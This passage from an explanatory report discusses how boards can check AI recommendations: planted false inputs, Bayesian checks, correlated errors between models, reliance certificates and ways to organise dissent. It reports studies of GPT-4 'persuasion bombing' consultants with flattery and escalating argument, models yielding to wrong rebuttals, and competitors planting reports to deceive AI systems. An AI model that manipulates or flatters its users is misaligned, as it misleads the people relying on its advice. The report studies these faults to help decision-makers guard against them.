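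Somebody gains from almost every decision, so a motive alone is poor evidence of deception. It matters more when the person who gains also supplied the information the system used. A seller who would profit from the deal deserves a closer look if they wrote the only market report, but could not have distorted the inputs if they supplied none of the facts.

### The market-entry case

Suppose the AI's estimate of a 70% chance of success depends on four inputs. In each of four new sessions, the analyst tells the AI that a different input is false and asks for a new estimate. The expected result is again the chance of success times 260 million, minus the cost of 100 million. The inputs and estimates are invented.

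| Input | Where the AI found it | Chance of success if it is false | Expected result if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading competitor is leaving | Trade press, the competitor's job adverts | 25% | −35 million |
| A national distributor has spare capacity | The distributor's website | 45% | +17 million |
| Demand is growing by 12% a year | An industry association's report | 50% | +30 million |
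| A licence takes six months | The regulator's website, two years ago | 60% | +56 million |

**Who gains?** The distributor would earn commission. The competitor might gain by selling its old warehouses to a newcomer. If it also competes with the firm at home, it might gain from the firm spending 100 million elsewhere. The manager who proposed the plan would probably run the new business.

**Which inputs could each party have influenced?** The distributor wrote its own website and may have supplied figures to the industry association. The competitor placed its own job adverts and could easily have given the trade press a story. The competitor has no obvious influence over the regulator's website, which is more likely to be out of date than manipulated.

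Of the four inputs, only the competitor's departure would reverse the advice if it alone were false. If any one of the others were false, the expected gain would be smaller, but entry would still be worthwhile on average.

This result depends on the AI's estimates, which may be too optimistic. If every figure in the table is ten percentage points too high, a false claim about the distributor would also turn the gain into a loss (of 9 million). If the distributor also supplied the growth figures, its dishonesty could make both inputs false. The chance of success might then fall to 30%, for an expected loss of 22 million. The analyst should therefore treat inputs from the same source as a single input.

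**Can the firm confirm it elsewhere?** The firm could ask two of the competitor's suppliers whether they expect orders next year, or send someone to see whether the competitor's warehouses are advertised for rent. The AI used neither source, and the competitor would find both harder to fake than a press release. Five more articles about the departure would add little if they all repeat the same release.

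**What would bait look like?** A deceiver knows the truth and can assume that the adversary is, in the words of a study quoted in War on the Rocks, "eagerly searching for its indicators". A clever competitor would therefore supply the signs that a firm would look for first. It could arrange press reports and a lack of job adverts at almost no cost, but cancelling supply contracts would disrupt its business if it planned to stay.

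Suppose that the directors think there is an 80% chance that the competitor is really leaving. Press reports would appear in 95% of real departures and 90% of false ones, so they raise that probability only to 81%. Cancelled contracts would appear in 95% of real departures but only 5% of false ones:

```
P(leaving | contracts cancelled)     = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05) ≈ 99%

P(leaving | contracts not cancelled) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 17%
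```

Pfaff gives a hypothetical military example of this search. A sensor network picks up armoured vehicles in an unusual formation, and staff suspect either a feint or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby. They work out what else they should be able to detect if either explanation is true, such as radio signals and supply vehicles, and then look for it.

### Asking the AI whether it was deceived

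Asking the AI whether any of its inputs look false would be the quickest check, but a false report convincing enough to change the recommendation may also go undetected when the AI is asked about it. Microsoft recommends a similar check, which is to ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. The references are much more useful than the AI's own assessment because a person can check them.

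An AI is just as likely to make the opposite error and report deception where there was none. In *Hallucinated scepticism*, Guttenbeil (2026), a lawyer, describes asking AI to attack his strongest documents and finding that it almost always invented weaknesses instead of identifying real ones. This is one person's experience, and lawyers may overrate their own documents. Suppose an AI reports possible deception in 90% of the cases where somebody misled it and in 80% of the cases where nobody did. If somebody misled it in 20% of all cases, a warning would raise the probability of deception only from 20% to 22%.

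Pressing the AI for a confession doesn't help. OODA Loop's *Beyond Hallucination* describes a user who uploaded a picture of two radar antennas. The model invented three descriptions, then said it had given two false answers, and under further questioning called its conduct "a conscious act of deception". The article treats this as proof of strategic deception. A simpler reading is that the model, having already misdescribed both the picture and its own errors, produced the admission the user was pressing for.

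*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) proposes comparing several independently developed AIs and trusting only the recommendations on which they converge. The idea comes from artillery, where a crew fires only after a second, independent calculation has given the same result. The second calculation protects against calculation errors, but it can't reveal that the target is a decoy, because both calculations only work out how to hit it. Several AIs can likewise agree because the same planted report has deceived them all.

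An AI can still help by listing the inputs behind its recommendation, with a source and date for each. The list may be incomplete, but it gives a human analyst somewhere to start checking.

### When to stop doubting

Anyone can keep asking whether the evidence is false, and then whether the evidence for that evidence is false. The CIA's dispute over Yuriy Nosenko shows where this can lead. As Heuer recounts in *Nosenko*, this KGB officer volunteered his services to the CIA in 1962 and defected to the United States in 1964, but some CIA officers believed he was part of a Soviet master plot. They took any valuable information from him only as a sign of how large the coming deception must be, so nothing he provided could count in his favour. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, the affair was so contentious that Heuer feared his position on it would block his promotion.

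Too little doubt also did harm. According to an introduction to Heuer's article, he cleared Nosenko, but this may have helped to discredit suspicion in general. The introduction links the outcome to the CIA's reluctance, over several later years, to suspect Aldrich Ames, an officer who was spying for Moscow. The link is hard to prove, since many other things could explain why the CIA was slow to catch Ames. Still, an organisation that has been through one bitter and fruitless hunt for deception may well be less willing to start another.

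Doubting the system also delays decisions, and an enemy can cause that delay on purpose. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 simulation of a crisis over Taiwan in which leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations and slowed their decisions by questioning the system's logic. An opponent who expects this only needs to make users think that someone has fooled the AI. Defense One reports that Chinese military writers also plan to swamp an enemy's computers with noise and false signals, which would slow decisions even if nobody believed the signals. In business, a competitor that is leaving a market could start a rumour that it is staying, and keep newcomers out for another year.

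United Nations University's *The “Doubt and Cross-Validate” Protocol* warns that "zero trust without technical literacy produces paralysis" and recommends informed skepticism instead. This advice is sensible but doesn't specify how much checking is enough. Decision theory offers an upper limit, since a check is worth no more than the loss it could prevent.

In the market-entry case, the directors think there is a 20% chance that the competitor is staying. If it is, entry has an expected loss of 35 million. A perfect check would prevent that loss:

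```
most that a perfect check is worth = P(input is false) × expected loss if it is false
                                   = 0.20 × 35 million
                                   = 7 million
```

This limit has to cover the cost of both the check and the delay. If each month of delay costs the firm 1 million, the firm could afford a perfect check that took three months and cost another 1 million. The supplier enquiry is imperfect, and the same kind of calculation makes it worth about 3.4 million. If the enquiry itself cost 1 million, it would be worth doing if it took one month, but not if it took three.

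Checks on the other three inputs are worth nothing by this measure, because the firm would enter the market whatever they showed. Weak checks on the decisive input can be worthless for the same reason. Entry is profitable on average as long as the chance that the competitor is leaving is above 30%. If contracts were cancelled in only 70% of departures, finding no cancellations would lower that chance from 80% to 56%, and the firm would still enter.

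Nobody can know that the 20% is right, but a rough range is often enough. At 5%, a perfect check would be worth 1.75 million, and at 30% it would be worth 10.5 million. A few phone calls are worthwhile across this range, but an investigation costing 15 million is not. A firm that could not survive losing 100 million should be willing to spend more than these averages imply.

The limit leads to a stopping rule with four parts:

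1. Check only the inputs that would reverse the decision if they were false, and count inputs from one source as one.
2. Before starting, use the stakes to set a limit in money and days.
3. Confirm each of these inputs through one channel that the system doesn't use, or through two independent channels if a mistake could cost lives or destroy the organisation.
4. When the limit is reached, decide on the evidence available. Reopen the question only for new evidence about one of these inputs, not for a new suspicion.

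Setting a deadline in advance also means that a rival spreading doubt can delay the firm only until the date the board has chosen. Military commanders may have minutes rather than months, so their staffs need to identify the decisive inputs and the channels for confirming them before a crisis begins. Defense One reports that *PLA Daily* has urged the Chinese army to add deception to its simulations so that officers learn to recognise and overrule bad advice from their own systems.

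The rule is untested, and its first part has a gap because nobody can recalculate a plan around an input they didn't think to list. An outsider who knows the market may notice the omission, but some uncertainty will remain. Probasco and colleagues compare it to tossing a coin, where enough tosses will show that the coin is fair but not how it will land next time. Similarly, if the board confirms that the competitor has left, it learns that customers need a new supplier but not whether they will choose this one, and checking the inputs further won't settle that.

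## Questioning the proposal and seeking second opinions

A board that has confirmed the facts behind a proposal can still doubt its conclusion. Many people would then raise the doubt with the AI, as they would with a colleague. When management consultants did this with GPT-4, it mostly gave them a longer argument for the same conclusion.

### Persuasion bombing

Randazzo, Kellogg, Lifshitz and their colleagues studied these exchanges at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and called the pattern persuasion bombing. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, consultants used GPT-4, released in 2023, to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and examined how GPT-4 replied to 72 consultants who tried to validate its answers. According to Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, validation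 meant checking facts, exposing inconsistencies or disagreeing outright.

GPT-4's efforts to persuade consultants escalated as they questioned its recommendations. It answered a first challenge with more statistics supporting its original recommendation. *Validating LLM Output?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, points out that the consultants hadn't requested many of these statistics. If a consultant pressed further, GPT-4 apologised, flattered the consultant and promised transparency, but kept its conclusion. As the questioning continued, it used a wider mix of appeals, claiming credibility, restating its logic and using a friendly "we". In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant hadn't provided any financial data.

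Published accounts give different sample sizes. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants instead of 72. Skills4Good AI, which sells courses on checking AI output, also gives 244 and counts 132 validation attempts. Most likely, 244 consultants worked on the case with GPT-4 and 72 of them challenged it. MIT Sloan describes a related study, also involving Kellogg, of 244 BCG employees who used GPT-4 to choose between three brands of a fictional company. If this explanation is right, about 70% of the consultants never challenged the AI, and only about 3% of the prompts were challenges. A firm might then gain more from getting people to question the AI at all than from preparing them for its replies to their challenges.

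### Did the replies make decisions worse?

The logs record how GPT-4 replied, but they can't show by themselves that its replies led anyone to a worse recommendation. The consultants chose whether to challenge it, so those who did may have been more skilled or received weaker answers. A direct test would randomly give some challengers an escalating reply and others a short, neutral one, then compare their final recommendations.

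An experiment by some of the same researchers comes closer to measuring harm. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) compared BCG consultants with and without GPT-4. Business Data Solutions' summary, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), gives the results for 758 consultants. On creative product tasks, those with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On a business case that the researchers designed to make the AI fail, 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it.

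GPT-4 therefore harmed decisions on a case chosen for that purpose. But the result would have been the same if consultants had accepted its first answer without question, so the experiment doesn't show that persuasion caused the harm.

Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that GPT-4 is an old model and that the case may have no correct answer. The first objection is serious, because newer models may respond differently to a challenge. The second is weaker. The two studies probably used the same case, and if so, 84.5% of consultants without AI chose the answer that the graders counted as correct, compared with the third expected from guessing among three brands.

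Downes adds that a business student might also defend an answer against a professor. Persistence is a fault only if the AI defends wrong answers about as often as right ones. An AI can also give in too easily. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that LLMs were easier to persuade when a user's rebuttal contained detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. Casual feedback, even without justification, swayed them more than formal criticism.

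An AI that sometimes digs in and sometimes gives way tells a director little by doing either. Suppose that 20% of bold proposals are sound, and that a challenged AI defends 70% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones:

```
P(sound | AI defends it) = (0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 23%

P(sound | AI gives way)  = (0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 16%
```

These rates are invented, but a firm can measure its own. The analyst collects twenty questions the AI answers correctly and twenty it answers wrongly, replies to every answer with the same objection, and counts how often the AI changes its answer. If it changes correct answers almost as often as wrong ones, arguing with it wastes the directors' time.

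### How to challenge a proposal

The BCG researchers advise people to check the AI's claims outside the conversation. For example, if the AI claims that two earlier entrants failed because they lacked a local partner, someone should read the firms' annual reports or call a former manager. Asking the AI whether it is sure is not an independent check, because the answer comes from the same source.

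When the board wants evidence against the plan, the analyst should ask for it in a new session, because the old one already contains the recommendation and the arguments for it. The analyst should ask questions whose answers a person can look up, such as which foreign firms have left the market in the past ten years, what reasons they gave and where they published them. A general request to attack the plan is less useful, because an AI may invent weaknesses to satisfy it.

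Directors should also count the new facts in a reply and ignore the number of arguments. Suppose a director objects that two foreign firms have already failed in the market, and the AI responds with a full page. An analyst might sort the contents like this (the reply is invented):

| What the reply contains | New fact to check? |
|---|---|
| Both firms entered without a national distributor | Yes |
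| Demand is growing by 12% a year | No, the proposal already included this |
| The chance of success is now 72% | No, the AI calculated it from the same inputs |
| Careful entrants can avoid earlier mistakes | No, it names no firm that did |
| The director is right to think about risk | No |

The only new information on the page is that this firm would have a distributor. If the firm confirms this, the two failures become a weaker reason to stay out. The other four lines shouldn't change anyone's estimate.

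Counting facts has limits, because an AI can also produce many accurate facts that are irrelevant to the decision. An argument that adds no new facts can still matter if it exposes a mistake in the objection, such as an arithmetic error, but the director can check the arithmetic without the AI's help.

Walsh reports two further suggestions. One is to ask the AI for neutral, academic answers. This may remove the flattery, but it doesn't correct false claims and may make them harder to notice. The other is to use "judge agents", which are LLM-based systems that criticise the output of other AI systems. A judge agent's second opinion is worth much less if its model makes the same mistakes as the model it is criticising.

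### Trusting what independent AIs agree on

Hill and Blair base their whole proposal for military command on second opinions. The "Alien Oracles" in their title are advanced AI systems whose best strategies commanders may be unable to understand. They open with the 1863 Vicksburg campaign in the American Civil War. General Grant planned to leave his supply lines behind, march between two enemy forces and attack the city from the rear. General Sherman thought the plan reckless and predicted defeat, but he followed orders and the city fell.

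Hill and Blair argue that AI can find patterns too faint for people to notice, and can improve by playing against itself, without human examples. The more creative the resulting plan, the less it resembles anything a commander knows, which makes it harder to understand. They doubt that explanations can solve this problem, because an AI's account of how it reached a plan may be inaccurate.

Hill and Blair would therefore trust only what several independently developed AIs agree on, and have a human investigate when the AIs disagree. They compare disagreement to the first shots of an artillery crew, which expects to miss and uses the size of the miss to correct its aim.

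Vicksburg is an odd example for this argument. Sherman understood Grant's plan and thought it was wrong, so explaining it was not Grant's problem. Sherman went along because he knew and trusted Grant, which is closer to relying on a track record than on agreement. If the campaign had needed both generals' approval, it would never have started.

The rule may also filter out the plans it is meant to make usable. If each of three independent AIs has a 20% chance of proposing a brilliant but unusual plan, all three will do so less than 1% of the time. They are more likely to agree on something conventional. Letting each AI propose its own plan first, then asking all of them to choose between the bold plan and an ordinary one without revealing which AI suggested what, would work better. An AI may recognise a good plan that it wouldn't have proposed itself.

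The comparison with artillery is also weak, because an artillery observer sees where the shell lands. When two AIs disagree, at least one is wrong, but nothing shows which one or by how much. The disagreement can still be useful if a person traces it to its cause. If the cause is that one AI predicts the leading competitor will leave the market and the other predicts it will stay, the firm knows what to investigate.

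### How much agreement is worth

Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. How much their agreement should raise a board's confidence depends on the correlation between their errors, *r*. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both models always fail on the same questions.

```
P(both right) = 0.7² + r × 0.7 × 0.3
P(both wrong) = 0.3² + r × 0.7 × 0.3

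P(right | they agree), r = 0:    0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09)     ≈ 84%
P(right | they agree), r = 0.5:  0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195)  ≈ 75%
```

With independent errors, agreement raises confidence from 70% to 84%. With a correlation of 0.5, it adds only about five points. The damage to the other half of Hill and Blair's rule is greater, because the models disagree less often and so expose fewer mistakes:

| Correlation of errors | Chance of being right when the models agree | How often they disagree | Share of the first model's errors exposed by disagreement |
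|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 42% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 34% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 8% | 14% |

If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second model will agree with about two-thirds of the first model's errors. A board that scrutinizes a recommendation only when the models disagree will miss all of these shared errors. When the models do disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the board's confidence in the first model's answer should fall from 70% to 50%.

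Agreement between models is even less reassuring when they endorse a bold plan. Suppose again that only 20% of such plans are sound, and that each model endorses 70% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. One endorsement raises the probability that the plan is sound to 37%. Two raise it to 58% if the models' errors are independent, but only to 43% if the errors correlate at 0.5 among sound plans and among unsound plans. In the market-entry case, entry breaks even at a 38.5% chance of success, so the board would be unwise to treat the second endorsement as decisive.

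### How often LLMs make the same mistakes

Researchers have mostly measured shared errors with multiple-choice questions, by counting how often models that are wrong choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of tests and 71 on another, and found substantial agreement even when both models in a pair were wrong. In those cases, two related versions of Meta's Llama chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so 99.87% of the time. A firm that consults models from two suppliers can therefore get nearly the same opinion from both.

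More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so choosing the two best models may make the second opinion less independent. This can still be a reasonable choice. If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.6, they are right about 84% of the time when they agree, the same as two independent models that are each right 70% of the time.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), a test of legal knowledge, found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models made independent errors and each was right only 70% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time. The tested models' errors must therefore have overlapped heavily, unless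 many of the models were less accurate than that.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, and the paper concludes from this that the models collectively know the answers, which doesn't follow. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right about 98.7% of the time. A board that asks many AIs will usually get at least one good recommendation, but it will have no way of telling which one it is.

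Some mistakes that models appear to share may be errors in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with ten options each and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. If models chose among the wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would be expected to share the most popular one. Shared training data could explain such agreement, but so could an incorrect answer key, which would make the models' failures look more alike than they are.

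These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not the correlation *r* in the calculation above, which also depends on how often one model fails and the other succeeds. They also come from exam questions, not strategy. Still, the models' shared preference for fashionable strategies suggests that their strategic errors overlap too.

A firm can use its own forecasting record to estimate how often two models are right when they agree. This record is a better guide than suppliers' assurances that their systems are different. If two models have answered the same fifty yes-or-no questions, agreed on forty and been right on thirty of those, they were right 75% of the time when they agreed. With only forty cases, the standard error of that estimate is about seven percentage points.

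A second opinion is more independent if the analyst uses a model from another developer and withholds the first model's answer. If someone else collects the documents for the second model, one planted report is less likely to deceive both. A person who knows the market and has seen neither answer will probably share fewer of the first model's errors than another LLM would.

### Judging one recommendation when nobody knows the right answer

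Even a good second opinion leaves a board with a recommendation that it can't check against a correct answer. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose asking how widely the recommendation holds. By epistemic warrant they mean the range of situations in which there is support for relying on it. Warrant differs from both truth and confidence, and they divide it into four categories:

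- No Warrant: the recommendation lacks support even in the situation described.
- Conditional Warrant: it has support there, but not in every reasonable, more specific version of that situation.
- Basic Warrant: it has support in all of those versions, but not in every reasonable broader or related situation.
- Strong Warrant: it has support in all of these.

Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it by varying the question and recording whether the model's choice between two options changes. Their procedure, which they call a reliance certificate, has four tests. An analyst could apply it to the choice between entering the new market and expanding at home. The results below are invented, and the prompt says only that the competitor is reported to be leaving:

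| Test | What the analyst changes | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| T0: repeat | Nothing; the same prompt runs in ten new sessions | 0 of 10 |
| T1: reword | The order of the options, or "which is better" becomes "which is worse" | 0 of 4 |
| T2: narrow | The competitor stays after all; the firm has to borrow the 100 million | 3 of 8 |
| T3: widen | Another firm in the same industry; a neighbouring country | 5 of 8 |

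The first test with a reversal determines the category. A reversal in T0 or T1 means No Warrant, one in T2 means Conditional Warrant, and one in T3 means Basic Warrant. A recommendation with no reversals gets Strong Warrant. This recommendation has Conditional Warrant, and the board can use the three reversals in T2 to identify what to find out before relying on the advice. The reversals in T3 don't count against entry, because advice for one firm need not suit its neighbours.

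#### Evidence for the method

Vardi and Sedoc tried the certificate on seven models, using 100 everyday and professional questions that each offered two options. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received No Warrant on 25 questions, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B received it on 81. Within each model family, the more capable models generally received stronger warrant.

They then asked 63 people the same questions, expecting more agreement where warrant was stronger. This relationship appeared in all seven models and was statistically significant in six, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.59. However, agreement among people is an imperfect standard. The participants split roughly 64 to 36 on whether coal or solar has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, a question few experts would hesitate over.

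Experts designed or reviewed another 40 questions, ten for each category. GPT-5.6 Sol's certificates matched the intended category 60% of the time, while those of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, matched it 30% of the time. For five of the six models in this test, warrant rose significantly in the order the experts intended. The method can therefore separate well-supported recommendations from poorly supported ones on average, but it often puts an individual recommendation in the wrong category.

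The certificate contains information that a model's stated confidence lacks. One question was whether an artist does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue. GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B each answered with a stated confidence of 100%, yet both models' answers changed when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. Claude Haiku 4.5's stated confidence was only 45% when it chose between Spanish and Russian as the more useful language to learn, but its choice was the same in every test.

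#### What the certificate can miss

The pass-or-fail rule is strict because a single reversal fails a test. If the model makes a recommendation 95% of the time, and the 14 queries in T0 and T1 are independent, the recommendation would still receive No Warrant about half the time. A board should therefore look at the number of reversals as well as the category, because one reversal in 14 leads to the same No Warrant result as seven, although only seven would suggest that the AI has no real preference.

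The opposite error is more troubling. A model that recommends entry to every firm in every situation passes all four tests and earns Strong Warrant. Vardi and Sedoc call such a model "stubborn" and advise organisations to check, before using a model, whether it gives the same category to very different decisions. The invented firms used to test for fashionable advice serve the same purpose. When a plan is meant to suit one particular firm, Strong Warrant should make the board more suspicious that the AI would have given any firm the same advice.

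The result also depends on the model. When asked whether labour costs or schedule delays matter more in estimating a project's cost, GPT-5.4 Mini received Strong Warrant, while the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol received No Warrant. If a competitor has planted a false report, a model that treats it as true may give the same bad advice thirty times in a row. The certificate can't detect this unless one of the variations includes a statement that the report is false, so someone who knows the market and can suggest what might go wrong should help write the variations.

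Thirty queries cost very little compared with a 100 million investment, so cost is no reason to skip the test. But Vardi and Sedoc warn that a certificate doesn't settle whether to act, because the same result can be enough for a cheap, reversible step but not for one that is hard to undo. Conditional Warrant might justify sending a trial shipment to the new market while the firm finds out whether the competitor is staying, but it wouldn't justify spending the whole 100 million.

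## Organising dissent in the group that decides

The tests in the market-entry case identified facts that would reverse the AI's advice. A director may already know one of these facts and keep quiet, because the chair likes the plan and everyone else seems to agree. Psychologists use "groupthink" to mean a desire for agreement that crowds out criticism. Organisations have several techniques for countering it, some much better supported by evidence than others.

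### What an AI adviser does to a group

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a workshop in which technology and regional experts discussed an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and to weigh its advice against that of the people at the table. Having another source of advice to assess slowed the discussion down.

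Workshop participants also raised the opposite worry, that people would defer to the system. An analyst might hesitate to contradict an AI that colleagues thought all-knowing, especially when time was short. One expert compared this to having Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, at the table.

Both reactions are plausible, perhaps even in the same group. People new to a system may question it closely, then stop after a few months of good answers. The workshop can't show which is more common, because the assistant was imaginary and experts invited to discuss AI will ask more about it than ministers would in a real crisis.

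Chivvis and Kavanagh also point out that an AI adviser can shift power between departments. If the US Department of Defense builds the best system, military views may carry more weight in a crisis. A firm has the same problem if the division that wants to expand abroad also runs the AI and writes the prompts. The analyst who consults the AI should therefore report to the chair or the company secretary.

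Discussion alone doesn't seem to protect a group from bad AI advice. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The groups followed the AI's recommendations more often than the individuals did, and over-relied on them more. In the Nvidia experiment, talking to peers made executives more cautious, but they had no AI advice to agree on.

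Decisions to use force carry an added danger, because advice passes through several people before it reaches a minister, and each may assume that someone else has questioned the AI system. This kind of groupthink predates AI. The Chilcot inquiry into Britain's part in the 2003 Iraq war criticised both the intelligence and the government's propensity for groupthink. The Ministry of Defence responded in 2018 with a handbook, *The Good Operation*, which tells staff that everyone can challenge a plan. This permission is useful, but junior officials may still be reluctant to challenge a plan in front of people who decide on promotions.

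### Secret first votes and speaking order

In a secret first vote, each member records a view before hearing anyone else's, and one person reports the results without names. A board that uses pre-commitment sheets doesn't need a separate ballot, because the secretary can list the directors' revised probabilities, such as 60%, 55% and 30%.

The best-known evidence that people conform to a group comes from Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing actors give an obviously wrong answer. Participants agreed with the group about a third of the time when they answered aloud, and much less often when they wrote their answers privately. A strategic question has no obvious answer, so directors have more reason to take their colleagues' views seriously, but can also more easily persuade themselves to agree.

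A small calculation shows what a board loses if everyone follows the first speaker. Suppose that a chair and six directors each have a 60% chance of judging correctly whether to enter a market:

```
everyone follows the first speaker:           60% chance of the right decision
majority of seven independent secret votes:   71% chance of the right decision
```

The real gain would be smaller, because directors who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. Secrecy is also hard to keep in a small group, where colleagues may guess who wrote the lowest number.

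A secret vote also shows someone who thinks they are the only doubter that others have doubts. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity. One person who challenges the majority frees others to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong.

After the vote, members speak in order of rank, from the most junior to the chair. A junior member who speaks first can't copy or contradict the chair. The practice dates back at least to the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around the year 200, in which judges in capital cases give their opinions starting with the most junior. There is little evidence for this exact order, but there is some for keeping the leader quiet. In a 1985 experiment, Carrie Leana found that groups with directive leaders discussed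 fewer possible solutions than groups whose leaders encouraged participation.

Each speaker should begin with a fact that the others may not know, because groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring experiment in which each member of a three-person group received two private facts about every candidate. Groups without help mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate, and only a third of them chose that candidate unanimously.

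### The premortem

A premortem is an exercise in which a group assumes that a plan has failed and explains why. Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied firefighters, popularised it in 2007. For the market-entry plan, it could work like this:

1. The chair announces that it is six years from now and that the firm has lost its 100 million.
2. Everyone spends ten minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure.
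3. Each person reads out one reason at a time, juniors first, until the lists run out. Nobody argues yet.
4. The group picks the reasons that would do the most damage and gives each to a named person to investigate.

The exercise makes criticism easier because it makes finding faults the task. A director who says that the distributor let the firm down is answering the chair's question and doesn't have to oppose the plan.

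The chair should say that the plan has failed, and avoid asking what might go wrong, because treating an event as certain makes people's explanations longer and more likely to mention specific events. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found this in experiments published in 1989. Moving the event from the future to the past made little difference. Advocates often cite these experiments to claim that imagining an outcome has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it, but the experiments didn't establish that the explanations were correct.

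In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins reported that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than listing pros and cons did. Klein was testing a technique he had promoted himself. Lowering confidence is useful if people start out too confident, as they often do after consulting an AI, but it would be harmful if the plan were sound and the board already doubted it.

People can imagine a dozen ways for any plan to fail, so the number of reasons a premortem produces is weak evidence of how risky the plan is. If a board runs a premortem only on a bold proposal, such as entering a new market, the familiar option of expanding at home will look safer than it is. The board should run one on that option too, imagining, for example, that the home market shrinks, or that a rival enters the new market first and uses the profits to cut prices everywhere.

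### Assigned critics and people who mean it

A devil's advocate argues against a group's preferred option because someone assigned them the job. The role guarantees that somebody objects, and colleagues can't easily blame the critic for objecting, but they also know that the critic may not believe the objections.

Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether it matters if a dissenter is sincere or has been assigned the role. As Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) explains, participants considered a compensation case and saw arguments that they thought came from other group members, but that the experimenters had written in advance. Two supposed members agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some groups, another member argued for a high figure, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments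 were identical in both cases.

Participants who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more support for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a sincere dissenter improved the number and quality of people's solutions more than a devil's advocate did, even when participants knew that the devil's advocate really held the assigned view. Announcing the role seems to weaken the argument. A chair should therefore look for someone who already doubts the plan before appointing a critic. The secret first vote will show whether such a person exists.

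These experiments show how dissent affects thinking, but they don't directly show that it improves strategic decisions. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, used a task closer to strategy. It asked 25 groups to draw up a plan for a complex, loosely defined problem, using either a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry, a debate between opposing plans. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than the others but took longer. An assigned critic can therefore be worth having when nobody in the group sincerely disagrees, though the experiment compared two kinds of organised dissent and can't show how either compares with none.

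### Red teams

A red team is a separate group that looks for weaknesses in a plan or plays the opponent. Unlike a devil's advocate at a single meeting, it has time to collect its own evidence. Two people from outside the sponsor's division could spend a week on the market-entry plan. One could play the leading competitor and work out how to keep the firm out of the market. The other could look for firms that tried the same thing and failed.

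Red teams make mistakes too, so a leader who adopts a red team's conclusion because it is bolder than the original is trusting the red team too much. In 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B challenged the CIA's estimates of Soviet military strength, and the CIA revised them. Many of Team B's claims later turned out to be exaggerated.

Leaders can also use organised dissent to get the answer they want. Before the Iraq war, a Pentagon office supplied its own account of the intelligence. Douglas Feith, who oversaw the office, defended its work as healthy criticism of the CIA, while Senator Carl Levin accused it of manipulating intelligence to support the government's policy. A red team should attack the leader's preferred option. It needs to be close enough to the decision for people to listen, but its members shouldn't depend on the plan's sponsor for their next job.

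### An AI as devil's advocate

An LLM can raise objections at every meeting without risking a career, so several researchers have given it the role of critic. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with 350 people in 120 groups, usually of three. As in the 2023 experiment, the groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Members first answered alone, then saw a prediction from an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case and decided by majority.

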